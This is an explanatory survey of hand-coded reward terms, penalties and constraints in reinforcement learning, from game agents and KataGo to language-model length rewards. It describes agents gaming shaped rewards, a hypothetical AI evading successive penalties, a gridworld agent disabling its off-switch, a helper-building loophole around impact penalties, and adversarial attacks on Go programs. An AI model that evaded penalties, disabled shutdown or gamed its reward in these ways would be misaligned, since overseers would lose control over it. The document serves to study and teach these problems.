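Each of the three quantities is the logarithm of the ratio of the agent's total to its opponent's, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. It is zero when the totals are equal and positive when the agent is ahead.

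Without shaping, the agent soon spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With shaping, it built up its resources and took fewer risks. Straka and Schmid report that the shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the unshaped one. After further training against several past versions of itself, the agent reached the top 25 on the public ranking.

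A correct potential-based bonus can't create or remove equilibria in a game like this. The unshaped agent therefore played recklessly because of how it learned, not because reckless play had any real advantage under the win/loss reward. With more or better training, it might have stopped.

The 71.9% figure is also less reliable than it looks. Its margin of error, 2.1 percentage points, covers luck in the games but not in training, because the comparison uses only one agent of each kind. Against the network that only imitated people, the shaped agent won 73.6% of games and the unshaped one won 68.8%, a much smaller difference. Some of the shaped agent's large advantage may come from a style that worked well against the unshaped agent in particular.

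### The 2026 agent

A year later, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) dropped both the human games and the shaping. Its agent started from random play and received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent spent two months on the public ladder, where it ranked first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The second record is less conclusive because it covers only 50 games, and the agent's true win rate against that player could be as low as 51%.

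The new agent also beat its predecessor 22–1, and Straka and colleagues attribute the one loss to a connection failure. The result doesn't show that the simpler reward was better, because the new agent also had a different network and more computing power. Its simulator ran about 78 times as fast as the old one on the same processor, and much faster still on a GPU. This generated experience so quickly that the agent could learn from its results what the potential had provided to its predecessor.

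Straka and colleagues still gave the agent a good deal of help. In the real game, generals are at least 17 steps apart, and an agent that moves at random almost never captures one from that far away. So they started with generals only 2 to 6 steps apart and increased the distance over five stages. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60% of its games against an opponent that moved at random. In the ten-step corridor, the equivalent would be starting the agent in cell 9. An agent that steps at random reaches the goal from there in 20 steps on average, compared with 110 from cell 0.

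Such a curriculum depends on the designer's knowledge, as shaping does, but that knowledge affects where games start, not how the agent is rewarded. Once the agent reaches the last stage, it is playing the real game for its original reward, with no bonus to exploit.

Straka and colleagues also masked illegal moves and kept an entropy bonus, which rewards unpredictable actions, but reduced it during training. Replacing this bonus with a term that pulled the agent towards hand-written strategies didn't help. The agent's objective therefore still contained a hand-coded term, but it wasn't based on knowledge of Generals.io.

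### How much did shaping help?

To measure the effect of shaping, Straka and colleagues trained eight smaller agents, each on one GPU. Four had only the win/loss reward, and the other four had the same reward plus a potential based on army and land. A 20% lead in troops was worth about 0.12 and a 10% lead in land about 0.11, compared with 1 for a win. The potential could not exceed 0.6, and it fell to zero when the game ended, as the guarantee requires.

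The shaped agents were slightly behind for about the first 1,500 rounds of training. Straka and colleagues don't explain why, but one possible reason is that the generals were still close together, so a quick attack was worth more than extra land. The shaped agents then took the lead and were ahead by an average of 150 Elo after 24 hours, or about 5,000 rounds. After 48 hours, their lead had fallen to about 90 Elo.

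Straka and colleagues matched each shaped agent with an unshaped one that used the same random seed. After 48 hours, the four shaped agents led their partners by 2, −1, 152 and 219 Elo. The gap had closed in two pairs but was still large in the other two. With so few pairs, the average lead is very uncertain, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −80 to 270 Elo.

Straka and colleagues suggest that the advantage of shaping shrinks further with more training. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they didn't train a shaped agent for as long as their final agent, which trained on roughly ten times as many frames as the agents in this comparison. We therefore don't know whether shaping would have made the final agent stronger, weaker or merely quicker to train.

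The results could also mean that early progress with a win/loss reward depends on luck. In a separate experiment without shaping, Straka and colleagues trained five agents with the settings they later chose for the final one. Two of the five stayed at a low level for 16 and 20 hours before they improved, and one of these was still weak after 24 hours. If luck is the main problem, shaping is useful mostly because it reduces the risk of a slow start. A designer who can train only one or two agents may care more about that risk than about the average result.

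### A shaped reward on a small budget

Most researchers have far less computing power than OpenAI had for Dota 2. In *Gym-μRTS*, Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021) trained agents for a small strategy game on a single machine, and the best agent took about 60 hours. The agents received 10 for a win and −10 for a loss, plus 1 for each resource harvested, worker produced or valid attack made, 0.2 for each building and 4 for each combat unit. The researchers picked these numbers by hand and hardly tuned them.

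With this reward, three combat units are worth more than a win. Discounting makes the imbalance worse. Huang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a win 500 steps away is worth only 0.07, less than constructing a building now. They avoided a much larger reward for winning because they had the impression that large rewards make learning worse.

Huang and colleagues' best agent won 91% of its games against a set of 13 bots, on the one map it had trained on. Every agent in their comparisons used the shaped reward, so it isn't clear how much shaping helped. Repeated runs of the same method usually collected similar amounts of shaped reward but won very different shares of their games. They call this mismatch a common drawback of shaping, because agents sometimes learn to maximise the shaped reward instead of winning.

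A comparison of two ways to control the game's units had a similar result. Agents using one method earned much more shaped reward because they built more barracks, produced more combat units and harvested resources more efficiently, but they didn't win many more games. Huang and colleagues used wins and losses to choose which agents to test further, so the shaped reward was less likely to mislead them.

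### What more training can't replace

The rewards for gold in Dota 2 and for land in Generals.io encode knowledge that an agent can learn from enough games, just as it can learn the value of a rook in chess. The 2026 Generals.io agent learned such knowledge from play. When an agent has less experience, as in Gym-μRTS, designers have a stronger reason to supply the knowledge themselves, even though they may get the reward weights wrong.

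Fixed rules for choosing actions can serve the same purpose. OpenAI Five used hand-written scripts to buy items and choose which abilities to improve. Berner and colleagues thought the agent could eventually do better without these scripts, but kept them because it was already good enough to beat the best humans. Removing such a rule can also cause trouble. When the designers let the agent decide when to pay to revive a dead hero, it did worse than the script, and the rest of its strategy adapted to games in which both sides made this decision badly. The designers avoided this by giving the agent control gradually.

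AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, is harder to classify. DeepMind rewarded it for following human build orders, the sequences in which players construct their buildings and units. An agent that explores at random would rarely find a coherent opening, so the reward can replace missing experience. But it can also express a preference for openings that people would recognise, and a reward for wins alone doesn't encourage that preference, however long the agent trains. We can't tell from AlphaStar's success how much the build-order reward contributed because, according to Huang and colleagues, the agent also learned from human replays and used a term that kept it close to a policy that imitated those replays.

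Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's car-racing agent, is a clearer case of a reward that encodes a preference. Its designers added penalties for collisions because they wanted it to drive fairly as well as fast. If bumping another car can gain a place, an agent rewarded only for the race result should learn to do it, and more experience would only make it better at choosing when.

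## Can a hand-coded penalty or ban stop unwanted behaviour?

A hand-coded penalty or ban can stop a specific act, but it stops the behaviour behind the act only if the agent has no similar way to get the same result. A penalty is weaker than a ban, because the agent will still commit the act whenever the gain outweighs the penalty. Gran Turismo Sophy's collision penalties make bumping another car less attractive, but gaining a place could still outweigh them. If the designers banned contact, an agent whose only objective was the race result might learn to crowd its rivals off the track without touching them.

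### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, expects this kind of substitution to happen repeatedly. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment and mathematics website Arbital, illustrates the argument with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers subtract 100 points for that. It then considers cocaine, and after they penalise every listed drug, it plans to research a new one. When they penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay people to do it, then to advertise heroin. After each correction the AI behaves well again for a while, which makes the correction look successful.

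In symbols, the AI has an objective U₁, and its best available option, X₁, is harmful. The programmers add a penalty P₁, and the best available option under the new objective, U₂ = U₁ + P₁, is acceptable. Later the AI can consider more options. The best of these, X₂, closely resembles X₁ but lies just outside what P₁ covers.

An AI tends to replace a banned behaviour with a similar one. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that this is because the AI probably chose the banned behaviour for its high reward. A close variant usually keeps whatever earned that reward.

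As an AI becomes more capable, it can think of more harmful options, and the programmers' rules become more likely to miss one. For a rough calculation, suppose the best acceptable behaviour is worth 10 points to the AI. The programmers then have to block every harmful option worth more than 10, not just the best one. If there are 100 such options and the rules have a 99% chance of catching each, independently of the others, the chance of catching them all is about 37%. For 1,000 options, it falls to about 0.004%. The independence assumption is pessimistic, since one well-chosen rule can cover hundreds of variants, but even a good set of rules is more likely to miss something when the AI can think of ten times as many options.

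Arbital gives three preconditions for the argument. The AI must choose actions for their consequences, or search in some other way that can find a substitute that is attractive for the same reason as the blocked behaviour. The domain must be too rich for the programmers to describe all the relevant alternatives. And the programmers must be unable to specify exactly what they value, since otherwise they could make that the objective and would need no patches.

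The argument fails where these preconditions don't hold. In noughts and crosses, a designer can ban the centre square and check that no other square is equivalent. A chess program can have an exact definition of winning, so its designer doesn't need an endless list of bad moves. A ban can also work when the agent is too weak to find the alternatives, or when every remaining harmful option is worth less to the agent than behaving well. In the ten-step corridor, banning "left" in cell 0 leaves only "right", so the agent has no other action to substitute.

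Arbital also compares the AI to people who exploit the letter of the law. When a profitable practice becomes illegal, a similar practice that is barely legal often replaces it. The comparison makes the argument more plausible, but it doesn't show how often substitution happens. Many laws reduce the behaviour they target because the closest legal alternative is less profitable or less harmful.

One critic in the article's comments agrees that maximising a goal with ad hoc penalties "looks totally doomed", but doubts that reasonable researchers would try to rescue such a design. He sees the problem as a reason to avoid building AI systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky's reply seems to be that advanced systems will probably end up maximising something over a rich space anyway. Both expect a growing list of penalties to fail in a system that maximises, but they disagree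 about which systems people will build.

Arbital suggests listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not do. This avoids unforeseen substitutes but also rules out good solutions that nobody thought to approve.

### A rule against passing too early

The Go program KataGo is a real test case for what happens after a ban. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents, or adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo. Each adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict its replies but couldn't see the network's weights.

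The first adversary won by making KataGo pass too early. The adversary took a small territory in one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo passed before capturing those stones, though it could easily have done so, and the adversary then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules used, KataGo earned no points for an area that still contained the adversary's stones. The adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

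When KataGo searched just eight positions per move, the adversary's win rate with this trick dropped to 15%, or to 88% if the adversary simulated KataGo's search exactly. The researchers wanted to keep their adversaries from getting stuck on the trick, according to *Pass attack* on their website, so they gave KataGo a fixed rule that let it pass only when all its legal moves were inside its own completely secure territory.

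The rule worked as intended against the passing adversary, which lost all 1,000 games to the protected version of KataGo. That version won 456 of 1,000 games against ordinary KataGo without search and 461 of 1,000 with search, so the rule may have weakened it slightly.

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary against the protected version, and it found a much more powerful attack. The adversary leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. Apart from this trick, the adversary plays Go badly, and a human amateur can easily beat it.

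| KataGo's search per move | With the passing rule | Without the passing rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% (1,048 games) | 100% (1,000 games) |
| 4,096 positions | 95.7% (1,052 games) | 97.3% (1,000 games) |
| 1 million positions | not reported | 82% (50 games) |
| 10 million positions | not reported | 72% (50 games) |

These are the adversary's win rates with the new attack. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move, and searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of his games without help from a computer.

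The right-hand column shows that the new weakness was there all along, so the passing rule did not cause it. The new attack is also not close to the old one, since it has nothing to do with passing. Finding it took about 2,200 GPU days, compared with 20 for the passing attack, although much of the extra training went into beating KataGo with search. The result therefore partly fits the argument. After the ban, the search for a way to win moved elsewhere, but the strategy it found was not the one nearest to the old attack.

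The analogy is also limited because the rule applied to KataGo, while the optimisation pressure came from its opponent. Passing early didn't serve KataGo's objective, which was to win, with a small extra term for the margin. In Yudkowsky's argument, a more capable agent is better at getting around a rule, but here, giving the restricted program more search made the attack less successful. The experiment is good evidence that blocking one weakness doesn't protect a system from an opponent who can look for others, but it doesn't show an agent evading its own constraints.

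### Retraining instead of a rule

A ban on early passing is easy to write because passing is a single, exactly defined move. A rule against losing a ring of stones would be much harder to write, because the program would first have to recognise which rings are in danger, and the network gets this wrong. KataGo's developer therefore retrained the network. From December 2022, 0.08% of its training games started from hand-made positions in which the ring attack was under way.

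By May 2023, the original ring adversary won none of 50 games against a retrained network that searched only 32 positions per move. But after the adversary trained further against retrained versions, it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, which now searched 4,096 positions per move. The adversary still used a ring but played slightly differently.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested KataGo after much more of this retraining. One of their adversaries exploited a different weakness, using what they call the gift attack. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. That recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, so a group that KataGo had treated as dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though one of the network's inputs marks moves forbidden for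 this reason. The attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but worked much less well against deeper search.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added examples of the gift attack and a new ring attack to the training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which makes KataGo build a larger ring.

| KataGo's protection | New attack | KataGo's search per move | New attack's win rate |
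|---|---|---|---|
| Passing rule | Ring | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Retraining to May 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retraining to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Retraining to December 2023 | Modified ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retraining to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Small group inside the ring | 65,536 | 42% |

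The last two rows come from an experiment in which Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but two new ones could still beat it. One of them was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for that version of KataGo. This adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move instead of 512, so the retraining provided some protection.

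These results suggest a trade-off between adding a rule and retraining. The passing rule blocked every attack that depended on an early pass, without any training, but it did not stop other attacks. Retraining rarely gave complete protection even against the attacks in the training data, though it made new attacks harder to find. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring, which fits the idea of a *nearest* unblocked strategy better than the earlier move from passing to rings did.

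Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts directly. A ring adversary still won 78% of games at 65,536 positions per move, so the type of network is unlikely to be the main cause.

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find faster ways to generate them. Their evidence, which runs to mid-2024, doesn't rule out that longer retraining would work.

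### Penalising side effects in general

A designer who can't list every harmful act can try to penalise something that many of them have in common, such as irreversible change. A robot crossing a room might break a vase because the vase is in the way and its reward includes no penalty for breaking it. A general penalty on side effects would cover vases, lamps and anything else the designer forgot.

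Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues proposed such a penalty in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability* (2018). It compares the current state s with a baseline state b, which is what the world would have been like otherwise. Let reach(x, y) be between 0 and 1, and higher the more quickly the agent could get from x to y. The penalty is

d(s, b) = (1/N) × Σ max[0, reach(b, y) − reach(s, y)]

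where the sum runs over all N states y. The agent receives the task reward minus β times d, where β is a fixed weight.

For example, suppose a robot can be on the left or right of a room and a vase can be whole or broken. If we ignore how long it takes to reach each state, the robot can reach all four states while the vase is whole but only two after it breaks. Breaking the vase therefore gives d = 2/4 = 0.5. With β = 1, the robot will walk around the vase if a shortcut through it is worth 0.3, but will break it if the shortcut is worth 0.6.

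The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that it isn't causing. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares), a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who is about to eat it, and an agent with this baseline takes the sushi off the belt.

The baseline can instead be the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. This removes the incentive to interfere with the sushi, but it can lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would carry it to destruction. It then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

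They solve this by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the agent has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe, so putting it back in danger brings a penalty. Agents with this stepwise baseline avoided both failures in the gridworlds.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) use the same baseline in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, but measure something different. They give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, which can be random, and penalise it for changing how well it could pursue them:

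penalty = β × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ is the action value for auxiliary reward i, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose an agent is probably about to be switched off, and each of two auxiliary rewards has an action value of 0.2 if it does nothing and 0.8 if it disables the switch. The penalty for disabling the switch is then β × (0.6 + 0.6)/0.4 = 3β. Relative reachability gives no penalty for this, because the agent hasn't lost access to any state. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the agent disabled an off-switch under relative reachability but not under their method.

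A gridworld with a few objects is an easy test because the agent can calculate the penalty exactly. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses a harder one, SafeLife, a set of tasks based on Conway's Game of Life. Patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules, and a careless agent can easily destroy them. With only one randomly generated auxiliary reward, the agent still completed its tasks and caused fewer side effects than an agent without the penalty, though it earned slightly less reward. It's encouraging that such a crude auxiliary reward was enough, but SafeLife is still much simpler than a house or a factory.

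An agent can also satisfy either penalty while still causing the kind of harm it was meant to prevent. Suppose a robot turns on a tap to fill a bucket. The stepwise baseline barely penalises this, because the robot could still turn the tap off. On every later step, doing nothing means leaving the tap running, so the robot can let the room flood without being penalised. This baseline stops the robot from putting the vase back, but it also removes the robot's incentive to undo the effects of its own actions.

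Stuart Armstrong has described a more elaborate loophole. An agent could build a helper that pursues the task reward while restricting the agent, so that the agent's own ability to pursue the auxiliary rewards stays the same as if it had done nothing. Because the penalty measures only the agent's abilities, it would be close to zero however much the helper changed the world. Building such a helper would require a far more capable agent than any in the gridworlds.

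### When the agent pays the price

All these penalties have a fixed weight, so the agent weighs them against what it gains from the behaviour. Keeping a bias small limits the harm it can do, but also limits what it can prevent. A penalty that can never total more than 0.5 can't deter an agent from anything that gains it more than 0.5.

Suppose a racing agent has ten chances in each race to gain by bumping another car, worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 points. Its designer will accept three collisions per race and finds by trial and error that a penalty of 7.5 points per collision works, because only three chances are worth more than that. The agent then gets better at using the space it gains, which doubles the value of each chance to 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 20 points. Seven are now worth more than 7.5, so it collides seven times per race.

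The designer could state the limit instead and let the training program find the price. This is the Lagrangian method. If d is the limit and C is the cost in the latest round of training, here the number of collisions, the program adjusts the price λ (the Lagrange multiplier) by

λ ← max[0, λ + η(C − d)]

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With η = 0.6, and an agent that fully adapts to each new price, the calculation goes as follows.

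| Round | Price per collision | Collisions per race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 6 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 5 |
| 4 | 12.9 | 4 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 14.1 | 3 |

The penalty then stops rising. If the agent improves again, the penalty will rise again, as long as training continues. Once the designer freezes both, the agent has only the behaviour it learned under that penalty.

A designer who wants no collisions at all could simply set an enormous price. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a value that is large enough to put avoiding costs ahead of earning reward:

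λ > R_max / [(1 − γ) × γᵀ × H × P]

Here R_max is the largest reward per step, T is the number of steps until the cost, H is the smallest difference between two costs, and P is the smallest probability of reaching a given state at a given point. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 100, H = 1 and P = 0.01, the penalty multiplier has to be about 27,000 times the largest reward for one step. This bound is cautious, and a much lower multiplier would often be enough. But a multiplier near that size would leave the agent with little reason to learn anything except how to avoid the cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) likewise notes that a multiplier that is too low allows violations during training, and one that starts too high slows learning.

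### When no fixed price works

Some limits can't be reached with any fixed penalty. Suppose the racing agent has only one chance per race to gain 5 points by bumping, and the designer allows an average of one collision every two races. The agent always collides if the penalty is below 5 points and never collides if it is above 5. At exactly 5, both choices score the same, so the agent may collide at any rate.

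Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a mathematical example of the same problem. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1, and the answer is x = arcsin ε. With a fixed penalty c, the program minimises cos x + c sin x instead. This sum rises and then falls as x increases, so its lowest value is always at one end of the range, and no value of c gives the right answer. If c is below 1, the program returns x = π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it returns x = 0, which keeps sin x further below the limit than necessary.

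An adjustable penalty can handle such cases, though not always smoothly. In the racing example, with η = 1 and a starting penalty of 4.9, the agent collides, the penalty rises to 5.4, the agent stops colliding, and the penalty falls back to 4.9. The agent therefore collides in every second race, which is the average the designer wanted. But if training stops at a random moment, the finished agent either always collides or never does. Ramirez and colleagues report that the simplest version of the method also fails to settle in their example, but that it found the right answer once they added a form of damping to the penalty adjustments.

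They also argue that a limit is easier to choose than a penalty weight. In one test, a classifier had to give a certain class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for an adjustable weight, 15 came that close. The adjustable version reached 84% accuracy at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They admit that a finer search would probably find a suitable fixed weight. In another test, finding a good fixed penalty took seven full training runs, while the Lagrangian method can solve the same problem in a single run that takes less than 2% longer.

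Ramirez and colleagues accept that a designer who mildly prefers fewer collisions, with no particular number in mind, may be better off with a penalty than a limit. Their more persuasive point is that limits make designers more accountable. Raising the limit from three collisions to five visibly relaxes the requirement, but lowering a penalty from 7.5 to 6 may look like routine tuning.

### Safe-reinforcement-learning benchmarks

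In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of fixed and adjustable penalty weights for learning agents. They used eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, in which simulated robots have to avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, to map the trade-off between return and safety violations. They then compared the best fixed weight for a given limit on violations with two methods that adjust the weight automatically.

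Neither way of adjusting the penalty weight was consistently better. The results varied by task and, within a task, by the limit on unwanted behaviour, because a small reduction in that behaviour can mean losing almost no reward at one limit and a great deal at another. The best fixed weight is a demanding standard, since Spoor and colleagues could choose it only after 250 training runs per task, and a designer with time for one run would have to guess it.

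One of their two automatic methods uses the simple rule from the racing example. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) had found in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that this rule tends to overshoot. The penalty weight is a running total of past violations, so it's still low when the agent first breaks the limit and still high after the agent has started staying within it. Their alternative, the other method in the comparison, also responds to the size of the current violation and to how fast the limited quantity is rising. A thermostat that turns the heating down before the room gets too hot works in a similar way.

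Researchers are still refining these controllers. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a method that also estimates outside disturbances and includes the two earlier rules as special cases. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) reports that adding a term to smooth the objective makes training steadier. Both papers report better results than earlier methods, but mainly in simulation.

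In a wider comparison, *GUARD* (2023) found that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, ahead of methods based on constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep every update within the limit. This safety sometimes greatly reduced task performance, and with robot arms the Lagrangian agents struggled to learn the task at all.

Not every test has favoured them. *Saute RL* (2022) compares several methods on a task where a simulated car drives past hazards to a goal. The table gives the safety costs during training. Its last column shows the cost that one episode in a hundred exceeded.

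| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 19.88 | 68.02 |
| Simple Lagrangian | 16.65 | 64.07 |
| Lagrangian with Stooke and colleagues' controller | 13.72 | 83.00 |
| Sauté | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The Sauté agent observes how much of its safety budget is left. The results may make Sauté look better than it is, because it is the paper's own method and the costs were measured during training rather than on finished agents. They still show a general weakness of limits on an average. The controller reduced the average cost by almost a third, but its worst episodes were worse than those of an agent with no safety term. A limit of three collisions per race on average permits an agent to have none in nine races and thirty in the tenth.

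In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) adjust the penalty weight λ after training has finished. They train a network to predict the immediate cost of each action, then multiply the action's probability by e^(−λ × predicted cost) and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have predicted costs of 1 and 0, λ = 2 reduces the probability of the first from 50% to about 12%. After each episode, λ rises if the agent went over its cost budget and falls if it stayed under.

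The adjustment lowered the average cost in all five test environments, but it also lowered the average return in four of them. It has two limitations. The penalty weight starts at zero in every new deployment, so the agent has to exceed its cost limit before the correction begins. The network also predicts only the next step's cost, so the agent isn't penalised for actions that lead to trouble later until the trouble is one step away.

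An adjustable penalty also can't correct a bad definition of the behaviour it penalises. Suppose the racing agent is penalised only for contact between cars. As the penalty rises, crowding rivals off the track without touching them becomes relatively more rewarding. Because this registers no collisions, the program stops raising the penalty, and the agent stays perfectly within the limit as the designer measures it.

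## What do hand-coded reward terms do in language models?

Most hand-coded reward terms in language models control the layout, length and language of a model's answers, and how far those answers stray from what the model would have written before training. Such terms usually do what the designer intended. A mild one reduces accuracy only a little, but a strict length penalty can reduce it a lot. Rewards for individual reasoning steps are riskier, because a model can collect them by padding its answers.

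A language model writes one token (word fragment) at a time. In reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token and the episode is one complete answer. The model writes several answers to a question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The score comes from a learned reward model or from an automatic check, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is right. It usually comes only at the end of the answer, which may be tens of thousands of tokens long. Designers also add their own terms for format, language, length and closeness to the starting model.

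### Format and language

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers that separated it from the answer (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). With these rewards, the model's score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A format reward rarely conflicts with the task, because a model can lay out a right answer as easily as a wrong one. It also stops affecting training once the model has learned the format. DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question (16 in this case) and judges each answer by its advantage:

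advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

When all 16 answers have the right layout, the format reward raises every reward and the mean by the same amount, so it cancels.

R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. When DeepSeek tested this on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters, the mixing got worse during training unless the reward was added. The reward kept the language consistent and maths scores about the same, but coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the output easier to read. More training on correct answers wouldn't have fixed the problem, since a correct answer earns the same reward in any mixture of languages.

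### Length

Reasoning models tend to write more as training goes on. The developers of *Kimi k1.5* (2025) found that this improved performance but made the model expensive to train and run. They therefore compared the lengths of the answers to each question and gave a correct answer of length ℓ an extra

λ = 0.5 − (ℓ − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A wrong answer gets the lower of λ and 0, so it gains nothing by being short. The program multiplies this term by a weight and adds it to the correctness reward, which is 1 for a correct answer.

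If the weight is below 2, every correct answer still scores higher than every wrong one, but the length penalty can still lower accuracy. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time when it answers briefly and 75% of the time when it answers at length. With a weight of w, brief answers earn 0.7 + 0.35w on average and long ones earn 0.75 − 0.5w, so brief answers earn more for any weight above about 0.06. The developers also saw signs that the penalty slowed early training, so they trained without it at first and then switched it on.

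*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, penalises only answers that come close to the maximum length. Up to 16,384 tokens there is no penalty. After that the program adds

(16,384 − ℓ) / 4,096

to the reward, which reaches −1 at 20,480 tokens, where the program cuts the answer off. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5, compared with a reward of 1 for being right and −1 for being wrong. The table shows how the AIME score of a model with 32 billion parameters changed as the developers added one technique after another.

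| Technique added | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | 30 |
| Ignore answers that the program cut off | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens gain probability faster | 38 |
| Gradual length penalty | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 |
| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

By default, the program penalized every answer that it cut off for length, even if the reasoning was sound. Removing this penalty gained 6 points, twice as much as adding the gradual one. But the size of each gain may depend on the order of the changes, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 3 points is about one problem.

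Skipping questions that the model always gets right also avoids a problem with combining GRPO and a length penalty. Suppose two answers are both correct, one has 1,000 tokens and the other 2,000, and the penalty is 0.00001 per token. The rewards are 0.99 and 0.98. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns them into +1 and −1, the same advantages that one right and one wrong answer would get. The penalty's weight cancels out, so the designer can't soften the penalty's effect on such questions by lowering the weight.

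Several 2026 papers measured how length control affects accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared several length-control methods on three models, four maths benchmarks and two coding benchmarks. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate length, whichever method was used. As reasoning got longer, the model's answers to a question varied more, but the most common answer kept improving, even where average accuracy had stopped rising or had fallen. A designer who plans to take a majority vote over many answers should therefore probably penalise length less than one who will use a single answer.

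A strict length penalty shortens output but can hurt performance. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the strongest penalty made answers much shorter but allowed only limited gains over the untrained model. As the penalty got weaker, performance improved and then levelled off, while answers kept getting longer. The paper uses about a third of the strongest setting. *StartLux-Decision* (2026) reports that a penalty starting at 512 tokens roughly halved reasoning length but cut accuracy on its main test to 52.9%. The released models use a threshold of 3,072 tokens instead.

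The effect of a length penalty also depends on how it is distributed across reasoning steps. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested several versions on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A fixed penalty for every step badly hurt the model's AIME score, presumably because hard problems need many steps. Dividing a fixed total penalty evenly among the steps did much better, with an average accuracy of 53.4%. The paper's own method, which varies the penalty from step to step, matched that accuracy and shortened the reasoning from 4,676 tokens to 3,486.

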